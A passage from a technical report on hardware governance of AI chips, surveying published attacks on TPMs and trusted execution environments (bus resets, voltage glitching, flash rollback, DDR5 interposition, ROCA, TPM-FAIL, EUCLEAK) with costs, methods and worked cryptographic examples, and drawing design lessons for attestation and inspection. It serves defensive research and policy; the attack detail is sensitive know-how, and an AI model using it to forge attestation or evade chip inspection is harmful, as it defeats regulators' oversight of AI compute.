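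Werling and colleagues demonstrated the attack on sealed disk keys, but Kauer had already noted that a reset breaks remote attestation too. After the replay, a TPM would sign the approved values and the verifier's fresh random number, and the signature, the log and the reference values would all match. If a regulator relied on a discrete TPM to prove which software controlled a server full of AI chips, the server could run different software and still pass these checks.

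*Not Discrete Enough* concludes that discrete TPMs are less secure in practice than firmware TPMs, despite having better certificates. A firmware TPM has neither an exposed bus nor its own reset line. The paper also disputes the TCG's view that passive attacks, such as recording traffic, usually take less effort than active ones. Recording requires a reliable contact on every relevant wire, whereas an active attack that resets the TPM needs only one suitable point on the board, and software handles the remaining steps.

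### Inside the processor

Jacob and colleagues attacked AMD's firmware TPM through the processor's power supply. When an AMD processor starts, a small security processor inside it checks that AMD signed its firmware. The researchers briefly lowered the voltage during this check, which made the security processor accept their own key in place of AMD's. They could then run their own code on it and extract a secret unique to that chip. The keys that protect the firmware TPM's state in flash memory are derived from this secret, so the researchers could decrypt all of that state.

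The equipment cost about $195, including $120 for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. With some experience, the researchers needed two to three hours to attack a new machine. They could repeat the decryption on the same machine in about 15 minutes, because the secret never changes. An attacker could therefore extract the secret before a laptop reached its user, and afterwards would need only a copy of the flash memory. Resellers and shippers of AI chips would have the same opportunity.

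Voltage attacks fail most of the time, but this is little comfort. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks*, give a success rate of 1.4% for one published example. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 76% after 100 attempts and 99.9% after 500. An attacker can set the machine to restart automatically and repeat the attempt all night. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment for voltage attacks costs between $50 and $600. Lasers are much more precise and can succeed almost every time, but they cost from $500 to more than $50,000.

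The attack on AMD's chips gave access to every key in the TPM, including those protected by a PIN or PCR values. BitLocker retained some protection when the user had set a PIN, because it also mixes the PIN into the encryption. But without the TPM to limit guesses, a graphics processor can try about 1,000 PINs a second, enough to try every four-digit PIN in about ten seconds. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll relied on the TPM alone to check the PIN, so the attacker didn't need to guess it.

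Few firmware TPMs have a Common Criteria certificate, so buyers mostly had no independent assessment of this risk. A firmware update could not remove the weakness, which was in the hardware and its permanent start-up code.

### Restoring an old count

In *Hello Again*, Werling and colleagues attacked the flash memory instead of the processor. A firmware TPM stores its count of wrong guesses in that memory. They tested nine machines by copying the memory, entering a wrong PIN or otherwise changing the TPM's state, and then restoring the copy. Seven machines detected the restored copy, but the other two, both AMD desktops, accepted the old state, including the lower count.

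Some newer machines guard against this with a flash chip containing a counter that should only go up. The processor compares the counter with the number in the stored state and rejects any outdated copy. The researchers defeated this check in two ways by inserting a small circuit board, built around a $5 microcontroller, between the flash chip and the rest of the machine.

On an HP laptop with an AMD processor, the researchers' board blocked the command to advance the counter and reported success. The processor never requested signed confirmation that the counter had moved. A Framework laptop with an Intel processor did request this confirmation, so the researchers exploited a weakness in the flash chip. A brief voltage drop exposed the key that signs the counter's value in chips from Winbond, the largest supplier of this type of memory. The researchers could then sign any value they chose.

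With the count restored at every restart, they had a machine type PINs at the HP laptop's login screen. It managed 4.14 a minute, including the restarts. All 10,000 four-digit PINs would take

$$\frac{10{,}000}{4.14} \approx 2{,}415 \text{ minutes} \approx 40 \text{ hours}$$

The TPM's normal limit of one guess every ten minutes would stretch the same search to

$$10{,}000 \times 10 = 100{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 69 \text{ days}$$

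These are worst cases, and an attacker would on average find a random PIN in half the time. The 40 hours is projected from a shorter demonstration, in which the machine tried 236 PINs in 57 minutes, not counting an interruption to fix the script. The speed-up on this laptop was larger than the comparison suggests, because Windows had set its TPM to allow one guess every two hours.

BitLocker's start-up PIN fared worse than the login PIN. Windows requires a restart after five wrong guesses at the login screen, but BitLocker lets the attacker make all 32 guesses that the TPM permits. On the Framework laptop, the researchers reached 34.1 guesses a minute. Trying all million six-digit PINs at that rate would take 20 days, compared with 19 years at the limit of one guess every ten minutes.

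Existing rules already required protection against these attacks. Microsoft's hardware compatibility programme requires many platforms to protect against an earlier state being restored, and the HP laptop carried Microsoft's Copilot+ label. The industry standard for the counters requires them to withstand power glitches when they advance, and Winbond's datasheet repeats the requirement almost word for word. Such requirements give little assurance until someone tests them by attacking a finished machine.

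An AI chip that stores used licence numbers in flash memory on the board would have the same problem. If possible, the chip should keep the latest number inside its own package. Otherwise, it should at least wait to run until the memory has returned a signed confirmation of the new number.

### Which kind of TPM is stronger?

For a laptop without a PIN, the evidence mostly supports the argument in *Not Discrete Enough*. A thief can reset a discrete TPM in minutes with a cable, while the voltage attack on AMD's firmware TPM takes hours and more skill.

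Jacob and colleagues, who included Werling, had taken the opposite view in 2023 for most other uses. They preferred discrete TPMs because to their knowledge nobody had extracted the complete state of one, so private keys were safer there and short PINs still worked. Tarnovsky's attack is an exception, since he said he could reach all the keys on his chip. But his attack took a laboratory and months of preparation, while the attack on AMD's chips cost $195.

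Considering the signing key and the measurements separately makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A discrete TPM protects its key well but can't verify the measurements it receives. A firmware TPM is harder to feed with false measurements, but its key may be less safe. A governance report needs both a safe key and true measurements, which favours a hardened security block inside the AI chip, with its own storage and no way to reset it separately from the rest of the chip. Such a block would cost more to design than either kind of TPM in a PC, but it would avoid the cheapest attacks on each.

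### Memory in data-centre processors

Data-centre processors from Intel and AMD can run a customer's virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts its memory so that the cloud operator can't read it. But the operator controls the building and can put a device between the processor and a memory module.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in a poster an attack they call TEE.fail, in which a device records encrypted traffic to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They did this for less than $1,000 with second-hand instruments, tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier study had priced the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. Related attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM had already worked on Intel servers with the older DDR4, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

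The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the device can recognize repeated data even though it can't decrypt the traffic. In a simplified example, a signing program first fills a table with four entries, numbered 0 to 3, and the device records their encrypted forms as K, R, B and T. The program then works through a secret number two bits at a time and looks up the matching entry for each pair. If the device records B, K and T, the program looked up entries 2, 0 and 3, and that part of the secret number is 10 00 11 in binary. With the whole number, the attacker can calculate the signing key.

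Chuang and colleagues used this approach to extract the key behind Intel's attestation from a fully updated server that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. They needed only a single signature to do this, and could then sign reports about virtual machines that had no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted data from the operator's software.

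Intel's earlier PC processors encrypted memory more strongly than its later server processors. Intel accepted weaker encryption in the server processors so that they could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. AI chips move far more data than a PC, so their designers would be under pressure to make a similar tradeoff.

The attack also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, without extracting a key from one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the normal check, in which a customer receives a quote from the processor about the virtual machine and a separate report from the GPU about itself. Chuang and colleagues forged the quote with Intel's key and took the GPU report from a different computer. Both passed the check, and the researchers ran AI workloads on a GPU without the promised protection.

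This attack works the same way as a compromised router presenting a healthy router's quote as its own. The GPU's report was genuine, but the customer depended on the processor's quote to know that the GPU belonged to that machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's design inherits the threat assumptions of the processor it works with. The attack shows that it also inherits the processor's weaknesses. An AI chip should be able to prove its location or operation count with its own key, without relying on its host computer.

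Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigation. A laboratory that tested these products against their makers' claims would have had no reason to try the attack. Newer research on AI attestation often makes the same exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove properties of AI models, excludes attacks that swap GPUs or place a device on the memory bus. This is defensible for a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards, but it rules out the main attacker that a regulator has to worry about, which is the company itself.

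Some users of these processors have responded by checking where a machine is, accepting attestation only from servers in known cloud data centres or from individually listed processors in places they trust. This works because they trust the operator of the building. The same approach would be partly circular for AI chips, because the location check depends on a key in the chip, and that key would be safe only in an approved location.

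### Widening the protected boundary

In nearly all these attacks, the attacker got in through something outside the security chip's certified boundary. The boundary for a governance feature should therefore include every part that can feed the feature false information, interrupt its power, reset it or restore its old state. On a typical AI server, that includes parts of the circuit board as well as the chip.

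Moving functions into the main chip removes some of those parts. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Part II* of their report on FlexHEG that signals are much harder to change when they stay inside a chip. AI chips have an advantage here because their fast memory usually sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot where an attacker could insert a device. Chuang and colleagues attacked the host computer's memory modules.

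The disadvantage is delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take one to four years to add such hardware to all leading AI chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for the most advanced AI work. They also consider adding a guarantee processor to existing products. This would be quicker, but an attacker could disconnect the processor more easily. A sealed enclosure around the whole board could compensate for this.

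Firmware is quicker still, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a well-timed voltage drop can defeat its signature check, as happened with AMD's processors. A feature that relies on signed firmware therefore needs circuits that detect abnormal voltage. It should also limit how often the chip can fail its start-up check, so that an attacker can't make 500 attempts overnight.

Cost should be less of an obstacle than it was for the TPM. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers might ordinarily accept an extra cost of 1–2%, and 5% to satisfy a regulation. On a $30,000 chip, 5% would be $1,500.

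### The cost of the next chip

A regulator can learn little about how much to worry from a report that somebody has broken a chip. The table therefore lists the resources needed for the first successful attack separately from those needed to repeat it.

| Attack | First success | Another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Probing inside a TPM | Six to nine months and about $200,000 | Six or seven hours in a laboratory |
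| Recording the disk key | $10 to $1,499 of equipment | The same equipment, attached again |
| Resetting a discrete TPM | Up to $5 of cables and some study of the board | Less than ten minutes for the same model |
| Voltage attack on AMD's firmware TPM | About $195 of equipment | Two to three hours |
| Restoring the count of wrong PINs | A custom board with a $5 microcontroller | Up to 40 hours for a four-digit PIN |
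| Recording server memory | Less than $1,000 of equipment | Nothing, while verifiers still accept the stolen key |

If the first success costs *F* and each chip then costs *c*, the average cost of breaking *N* chips is

$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

Wilson reports that time on Tarnovsky's microscope cost $350 an hour, so seven hours would cost $2,450. A smuggler who spent $200,000 developing the attack and used it on 1,000 chips would add $200 per chip, for a total of $2,650, less than a tenth of the price of a $30,000 AI chip. One microscope would need about 290 days of continuous work to process all 1,000 chips. This delay may matter more than the money because AI chips become outdated quickly.

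The calculation is only illustrative, since a modern AI chip has much smaller features than a TPM from 2010 and its security block could be far harder to probe. But it shows why a large *F* is poor protection against an organised smuggler. The designer should try to raise *c*, above all by ensuring that extracting a key ruins the chip, because a smuggler gains nothing from the location key of a chip that no longer computes.

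The last row of the table shows the most dangerous case, because an attacker could use one stolen key to certify any number of machines. A regulator can limit the damage by keeping a register of individual chips and accepting each key for one chip only. It would then notice if the same key was used in two places or two clusters. This would have exposed a GPU report borrowed from another machine, if both machines had to report to the same regulator.

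Physical access may also become unnecessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret behind their attestation keys. A strong enclosure does not protect against such an attack.

### Tamper evidence and inspection

Tamper evidence has to outlast the attack, because an attacker who has stolen a key from an ordinary board can remove a cable, a spring-loaded probe or a memory device and keep the key. An inspector who arrived a month later might find nothing unusual. The board would need a seal that nobody can open and replace unnoticed, and even then a measurement taken from outside the seal might escape detection.

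Petrie and Aarne think that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what a developer has done, because tampering with a large number of devices would not go unnoticed. If an owner has tampered with a share *s* of its chips and an inspector examines *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$1 - (1 - s)^{n}$$

If the owner has opened one chip in ten, an inspector who checks 30 chips at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one opened chip. That chance falls to 26% if the owner has opened only one in a hundred, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%.

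O'Gara and colleagues described how a handful of compromised devices could link groups of chips that are supposed to stay separate. If an owner altered three chips in a data centre of 10,000, an inspector who examined 300 would have only a 9% chance of finding any of them. Either inspectors would have to check the seals on all the chips, perhaps with automatic equipment, or the cluster limit would have to hold even when a few chips are compromised.

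Evidence of tampering is not enough to support promises about what a chip will do in the future, so for those promises Petrie and Aarne rely on the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker can compromise it.

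## Testing the cryptography inside certified chips

The cheapest attacks on TPMs bypassed the security chip. But between 2017 and 2024, researchers also reported three serious flaws in the cryptography that such chips perform: ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK. All three could expose private keys and affected products that laboratories had certified. An attestation feature depends entirely on its private key, so AI chip designers need to understand how these flaws worked and why the laboratories missed them.

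### ROCA: primes with a pattern

An RSA key pair starts with two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The chip multiplies them to get *N*, which it makes public. Anyone who can split *N* back into *p* and *q* can calculate the private key. In a 2048-bit key, each prime is about 300 decimal digits long, and nobody can split *N* in practice if the chip chose the primes at random.

Finding random primes is slow work for a small chip, which has to pick a number, test whether it is prime and start again if it isn't. Infineon used a shortcut in the software library for its security chips. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out from a large sample of keys that every prime from this library had the form

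$$p = kM + (65537^{a} \bmod M)$$

Here *k* and *a* are secret, and *M* is a fixed number that anyone can calculate. For a 2048-bit key, *M* is the product of the first 126 primes. No power of 65537 shares a factor with *M*, so the formula never produces a number divisible by 2, 3, 5 or any other prime factor of *M*. The chip therefore spends less time testing numbers that aren't prime.

A toy version with *M* = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 shows how this shortcut limits the choice of primes. An ordinary prime larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210. Powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them, including 17, 47, 79 and 143. With *a* = 2 and *k* = 2, the formula gives *p* = 2 × 210 + 79 = 499. With *a* = 5 and *k* = 1, it gives the second prime, *q* = 210 + 47 = 257.

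Real keys lose far more of their randomness. In a 2048-bit key, each prime is 1,024 bits long and *M* is 971 bits long, which leaves about 53 bits for *k*. The remainder can take about 2²⁵⁶ values. The library therefore chose each prime from roughly 2³⁰⁹ candidates instead of nearly 2¹⁰²⁴.

The pattern also shows up in the public key, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. In the toy example, *N* is 499 × 257 = 128,243, which leaves a remainder of 143 when divided by 210, one of the 12 permitted remainders. The full test on a real key takes microseconds. Nemec and colleagues tried it on three million keys from the library, and it identified every one. It raised no false alarms on a million keys from OpenSSL, a widely used free library.

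An attacker who recognises a weak key must still find *p*, and 2³⁰⁹ candidates are too many to try. The attack uses Don Coppersmith's method for completing a partly known prime. If the attacker knows the remainder when *p* is divided by a number more than half as long as *p*, the method calculates the rest of *p*. The attacker can therefore guess *a*, run Coppersmith's method, and check whether the result divides *N*.

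With the full *M*, a 2048-bit key would still take up to 2²⁵⁵ guesses. But *M* is much longer than Coppersmith's method requires, so the attacker can drop some of its factors. Dropping the 7 from the toy *M* gives 30, and powers of 65537 have only 4 different remainders when divided by 30. By choosing which factors to drop, the researchers reduced the search for a 2048-bit key to about 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

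| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 × 10⁹ years | Out of reach |

On average, an attack takes half the computing time of the worst case. The work is easy to split among computers, so 1,000 cores would break a 2048-bit key in at most 51 days. A 4096-bit key is easier to break than a 3072-bit one because the library used a larger *M* for it, which let the attacker drop more of *M*'s factors.

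The researchers broke randomly chosen 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys. For 2,048-bit keys, they generated 137,000 on a card, used the private keys to pick the 24 that would be quickest to break, and broke each of those within a week. The figure of 141 years is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one, because every guess takes about the same time.

The researchers also tested TPMs in 41 laptop models and found that 10 produced weak keys. Version 1.2 of the TPM supports only 2048-bit RSA keys, so its owners could not switch to a safer length. An attacker who broke a TPM's endorsement key could pass off a key made in software as one from a genuine TPM. Breaking the attestation key would let an attacker forge quotes. Both attacks require only the public key, which every verifier must have to check a quote, and no access to the TPM.

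### TPM-FAIL: signatures that finished too soon

TPMs can also sign with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that on some TPMs the time taken to sign revealed the private key.

For each ECDSA signature, the chip picks a new secret random number *u*, which it uses once. The private key *d* stays the same. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

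$$u \cdot s \equiv h + r \cdot d \pmod{n}$$

Here *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a fixed public number about 256 bits long. The notation means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Everything in the equation is public except *u* and *d*. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the key is safe as long as *u* stays secret.

Suppose *n* is 101 and a signature has *h* = 40, *r* = 15 and *s* = 77. Rearranging the equation gives

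$$u \equiv 32 + 12d \pmod{101}$$

An attacker who learned that *u* was 5 could calculate that *d* is 23, because 32 + 12 × 23 = 308, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101. Without *u*, almost any value of *d* is possible.

To calculate *r*, the chip multiplies a point on the curve by *u*, working through the binary digits of *u* from the most significant to the least. The code in Intel's firmware TPM processed the digits in groups of four and skipped any groups at the start that were all zeros. Each skipped group saved about one millisecond out of 130. An unusually quick signature therefore meant that *u* began with at least four zeros and was less than a sixteenth of the maximum.

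In the toy example, a quick signature means *u* is at most 6. The equation above then allows only six values of *d*: 6, 23, 48, 65, 82 and 90. Suppose a second quick signature gives *u* = 44 + 7*d*, which allows only 9, 23, 52, 66, 81 and 95. Only 23 is on both lists, so the attacker has found the key without knowing either value of *u* in advance.

A real key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to list, but the same reasoning shows how many signatures the attacker needs. Each quick signature rules out fifteen sixteenths of the remaining keys, giving four bits of information, so about 256 ÷ 4 = 64 quick signatures should identify the key. The attacker then uses a lattice, a regular grid of points with roughly as many dimensions as there are signatures. The attacker builds the grid from the public parts of the signatures so that the correct values of *u*, which are unusually small, correspond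 to a point unusually close to the centre. Standard algorithms can find this point without trying every key, and its coordinates reveal *d*.

Moghimi and colleagues needed 78 quick signatures to succeed 92% of the time. A random *u* begins with four zeros once in 16 signatures, so the attacker has to collect about

$$78 \times 16 = 1{,}248$$

The Intel TPM produced 385 signatures a minute, so collecting them took less than four minutes. The lattice calculation added about one more.

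| TPM | Attacker's position | Signatures | Collection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator of the computer | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user of the computer | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Another computer on the local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator of the computer | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

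The network attack targeted a virtual private network (VPN) server that used its TPM to sign a message whenever somebody connected. The researchers connected repeatedly and timed the replies. Network delays blurred the differences, so they looked for values of *u* that began with eight zeros, which stand out more but occur only once in 256 signatures. They needed 34 of these and could pick out only about one in five, which raised the total to 44,032 signatures. Their two computers were connected through a single switch, so an attack across the internet would face more noise and would probably take longer.

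The TPM's command for producing quotes leaked in the same way when it used a related signature method, and about 1,040 signatures were enough to recover the signing key. Software on a computer could therefore steal the key used to sign reports about that computer.

STMicroelectronics' chip, which had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, skipped leading zeros one digit at a time. A Nuvoton TPM took the same time for every ECDSA signature. The signing time on an Infineon TPM varied, but the researchers found no pattern they could use.

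### EUCLEAK: a leak in the division

Infineon's variation may have come from a part of the calculation that the 2019 study did not analyse. To obtain *s*, the chip has to divide by *u*, which in this kind of arithmetic means finding its modular inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *u*. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) of NinjaLab, a French company that tests security chips, found that Infineon's chips leaked information during this step.

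Infineon used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which consists of repeated divisions. With *n* = 101 and *u* = 7, it goes as follows:

- 101 = 14 × 7 + 3
- 7 = 2 × 3 + 1
- 3 = 3 × 1 + 0

The quotients 14, 2 and 3 are enough to work backwards to 7. Other values of *u* give different quotients and often take a different number of divisions. For example, 62 takes seven. Infineon's chips took longer on some divisions than others, and the timing revealed enough to reconstruct the number the chip was inverting, even though it did not reveal each quotient exactly.

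Infineon had tried to guard against this by having the chip multiply *u* by a random number, called a mask, before the inversion and remove the mask afterwards. But the mask was only 32 bits long, so an attacker who reconstructed the masked number could try all 4.3 billion masks and check each resulting private key against the public one. A mask as long as *u* would have made that search impossible, and Infineon later adopted this fix.

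Roche timed the separate divisions by holding a small electromagnetic probe just above the chip. The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. He used a more expensive oscilloscope for one device but was confident that the cheaper one would have worked. The attack takes a few minutes with the opened device and then about a day of computing. Roche thought better software could cut the computing time to less than an hour.

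Developing it took much longer. Roche worked on the project in bursts over two years and abandoned it for a while in 2023, after his first method failed. He learned how the chip worked by studying a smart card from the Chinese company Feitian. The card contained a similar Infineon chip and let him load keys of his choice. It could also verify signatures. Verification uses only public numbers, so Infineon had left out the mask, and Roche could watch the chip invert numbers he already knew.

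He carried out the complete attack on the Feitian card and on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for signing in to websites. On an Infineon TPM he saw the pattern of the same inversion but did not extract a key. He still concluded that Infineon's TPMs were affected, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. Roche (2025), in a talk also titled *EUCLEAK*, listed 12 affected versions of Infineon's TPM firmware. The evidence that TPMs contained the flawed code is therefore strong, but none of these accounts shows how hard the flaw is to exploit on a TPM. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work by the security company NCC Group on reproducing the attack for a client.

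The affected chips and library had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, by Roche's count. The TPMs were evaluated at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade.

### Why the laboratories missed them

No test of whether the chip worked would have caught ROCA. Infineon's library generated real primes, and the keys encrypted and signed correctly. The chip's random number generator was also sound, but the way the library used the random numbers made the keys weak.

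Researchers had already used Coppersmith's method to break keys from certified smart cards. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013) describes how they recovered 184 private keys from Taiwanese identity cards. Those cards had faulty random number generators, so a laboratory that responded by testing generators more strictly would still have passed Infineon's chips.

With hindsight, a laboratory could have found the pattern in minutes. Any *N* from the flawed library leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, while an ordinary *N* leaves each remainder from 1 to 10 equally often. If a laboratory had generated 20 ordinary keys, the chance that all of them would leave 1 or 10 is

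$$\left(\frac{2}{10}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{95 \text{ trillion}}$$

The evaluation rules did not require this test, so a laboratory would have had to think of it on its own. Patel points out that the Common Criteria methodology prescribes no step for finding unknown flaws, so evaluators start from published attacks.

This explains EUCLEAK particularly well. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version of Euclid's algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that describes the algorithm as safe. An evaluator who followed the literature would have had reason to approve it.

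The leak in STMicroelectronics' chip is much harder to excuse. Researchers had published a remote timing attack on ECDSA in 2011, and the chip's protection profile required resistance to such attacks. To find the leak, the laboratory only needed to request tens of thousands of signatures with a known key, time them, and compare the times with the lengths of *u*. It may have timed too few signatures or not measured precisely enough, but Moghimi and colleagues do not establish what it did.

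Outsiders could not check Infineon's source code because the company gave developers its library only in compiled form. Nemec and colleagues noticed that the library's way of generating primes resembled a published method by the cryptographers Joye and Paillier. That method uses a randomly chosen number where Infineon always used 65537, and it does not have the flaw. An outside cryptographer who could read Infineon's code might have spotted the difference years earlier.

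Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied its library without source code even for certification, while Roche writes that evaluation laboratories do see the code. Both statements may be true if the laboratory that evaluates Infineon's library receives the source code, but a laboratory that evaluates another company's product built on the library receives only the compiled version and Infineon's certificate.

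If so, one missed flaw could spread through many certificates. Feitian's card, for example, had its own EAL5+ certificate. Roche counted only certificates for the chips together with Infineon's library, so well over 80 certificates depended on the library.

Those 80 evaluations also gave less assurance than their number suggests. If each had been an independent attempt with a 5% chance of finding the leak, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been

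$$0.95^{80} \approx 1.7\%$$

The evaluations were not independent of one another, because one German laboratory, TÜViT, performed them all and had little reason to start from scratch each time on code it had already approved. Janovsky and colleagues describe a fourth key-recovery flaw in products with high-level certificates, a leak called Minerva, which also concerned the one-time number in ECDSA signatures.

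### The laboratories' defence

The public record understates what laboratories catch, because the flaws they find before certification usually stay in confidential reports, while those that researchers find afterward are publicized. Outsiders cannot tell how many leaks TÜViT made Infineon fix before 2010 or since.

AVA_VAN grades also cover only attacks up to a certain difficulty, and EUCLEAK took a specialist two years, on and off, to develop. A laboratory that spent that long on one step of one calculation could certify very few products. Roche advised people to keep using affected YubiKeys because the keys still protected them from fake websites, and a thief would need physical access, costly equipment and expertise to carry out the attack.

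This is a reasonable defence for a sign-in device, but all three attacks became much easier once their methods were public. EUCLEAK now takes a few minutes of measurement, and breaking a ROCA key takes no laboratory skill. A grade based on how hard an attack was to discover can be far too high a year later. Moghimi and colleagues recommended replacing one-off evaluations with a process that keeps up with new attacks.

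The attack on STMicroelectronics' chip required administrator rights on the computer, and the network attack worked only on Intel's firmware TPM. However, a TPM is supposed to protect its keys even if an attacker controls the operating system, and the owner of an AI server has administrator rights from the start.

### Protecting the attestation keys of AI chips

A flaw like these in a security block that rival chipmakers share, such as Caliptra, could affect all their attestation keys at once. Old code can add to the risk. Intel told the researchers that its leaky firmware TPM contained an outdated version of the company's own cryptographic library, and earlier versions of that library were already known to have leaks of this kind.

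An attacker has to break each key with the ROCA flaw separately. In 2017, breaking a 2,048-bit key on rented computers cost about $20,000 on average. That would have been too much to pay for most laptops, but a smuggler might pay it for a $30,000 AI chip. If an attacker broke so many keys that the price of the computers was negligible per key, each key would have cost about $470 in electricity. The attack does not require touching the chip, so an inspector who checked the seals would find no sign of it.

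The key a maker uses to certify its chips is a much better target, so the maker should not generate it with the library its chips use. Nemec and colleagues suggest generating important keys with two or more independent implementations. An elliptic-curve private key can be the sum of two secret numbers generated by devices from different suppliers. An attacker who can predict only one of the numbers still doesn't know the private key.

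The designer can also limit how many signatures an owner can collect. If a chip answered one location challenge an hour, an attacker would need 52 days to collect 1,248 signatures and more than four and a half years to collect 40,000. This would work only if the chip enforced the limit and answered only challenges that a recognised landmark had signed, because an owner could otherwise send thousands of challenges an hour. The limit would have no effect on ROCA and little on EUCLEAK, which needs only a few minutes of measurements.

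The complexity of an AI chip is not much of a defence against electromagnetic measurements. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports recovering ECDSA secrets in tests on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, and a Fairphone 4 smartphone. Modern phone processors run at more than two billion cycles per second and have several groups of cores working at once, but this activity did not hide the signal. An AI chip draws far more power and may be noisier, but a designer should measure the leak rather than assume that the noise hides it.

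Outsiders found all three flaws because they had something to test. Moghimi and colleagues bought ordinary computers and wrote their own timing tool, which they published. Roche needed a card that accepted known keys. Nemec and colleagues could measure ROCA's spread among identity cards on a large scale only in Estonia, because it had a public directory of keys. Of the roughly 130,000 citizens they sampled, 55% had weak keys on their cards.

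The maker of a governance chip could provide all of this deliberately:

- the source code and circuit design of the block that generates keys and signs reports
- test chips that are identical to the real ones except that researchers can load known keys
- the tools and measurements that the laboratory used
- a list of the public keys of chips in use, without their owners' names, so that researchers can look for patterns

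Openness would also help attackers. Roche might never have succeeded with only a closed YubiKey, and a test chip would be as useful to a state laboratory as it was to him. But a state could probably get similar information by buying chips and taking them apart, or by bribing an employee, and it would have no reason to report what it found. Secrecy therefore mainly hinders researchers who would publish their findings. The maker can give them another reason to look for flaws by paying for the ones they report, as Intel did when it rewarded Moghimi and colleagues for three vulnerabilities.

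Outsiders also need access to check a repair. Infineon offered Roche a TPM with the corrected library, but he declined to test it. He thought it would be very hard to confirm the longer mask without the source code, so he left that check to the evaluation laboratory.

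## Repairing chips after a flaw is found

A corrected design does not repair chips already in use. The maker has to warn the companies that used the chip, and those companies have to work out which of their products contain the flaw. Owners then have to install a fix and replace any keys the flaw exposed. ROCA, the flaw in Infineon's RSA keys, made all of these steps necessary in 2017. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of affected chips at one billion or more.

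### Estonia's late warning

About 800,000 of those chips were in Estonian identity cards. Estonians used the cards to log in and sign documents in nearly 5,000 public and private services, most of which could no longer go back to paper and handwritten signatures.

On 20 June 2017, an affected Austrian health-services provider reported the flaw in a confidential memo that went to every EU member state. Janovsky and colleagues later examined what Estonia could have learned from the memo, which described a weakness in RSA key generation and identified two card products. It named the company that had assembled those products but not Infineon. Estonia used a different card with a different Infineon chip, so its officials had no obvious reason to think the warning concerned them.

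The researchers who discovered the flaw told the Estonian government about it at the beginning of September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. The government's suppliers and the international warning system had both failed to alert it. The Estonian Information System Authority concluded that governments had designed the warning system for incidents that had already caused harm, and that it handled undiscovered or unexploited weaknesses poorly.

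### Finding the affected products

The references between card and chip certificates could in principle have led Estonia to the answer, but only if an expert had first realised that Infineon's library was the common factor. Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from the two products in the memo to two certificates for an Infineon chip, and from there to more than a hundred others, but Estonia's card was not among them. They could reach it only by starting from every chip that used version 1.02.013 of the library.

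The public record was also incomplete. The entry for ROCA in the US National Vulnerability Database gave the library's version number but listed mostly laptops with affected TPMs. Most of Infineon's smart cards were vulnerable too. The researchers' software, sec-certs, linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

A reference is only a reason to investigate. For example, one of Athena's smart cards had the Minerva timing leak. Athena had built the card with another company's certified toolkit, which offered both protected functions and faster unprotected ones. Athena probably used the unprotected ones by mistake, so another card built with the same toolkit might be safe.

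Researchers who discover a flaw can also underestimate how many certified products it affects. The TPM-FAIL paper named one certificate for the vulnerable STMicroelectronics chip, while sec-certs found six with matching firmware versions.

Tracing a flaw should be much easier for AI chips if makers register the version of every shared circuit and software library in each chip model. A regulator who learned of a flaw in Caliptra could then look up the affected models the same day. Signed firmware reports would help find the individual chips that still needed an update.

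### New firmware and old keys

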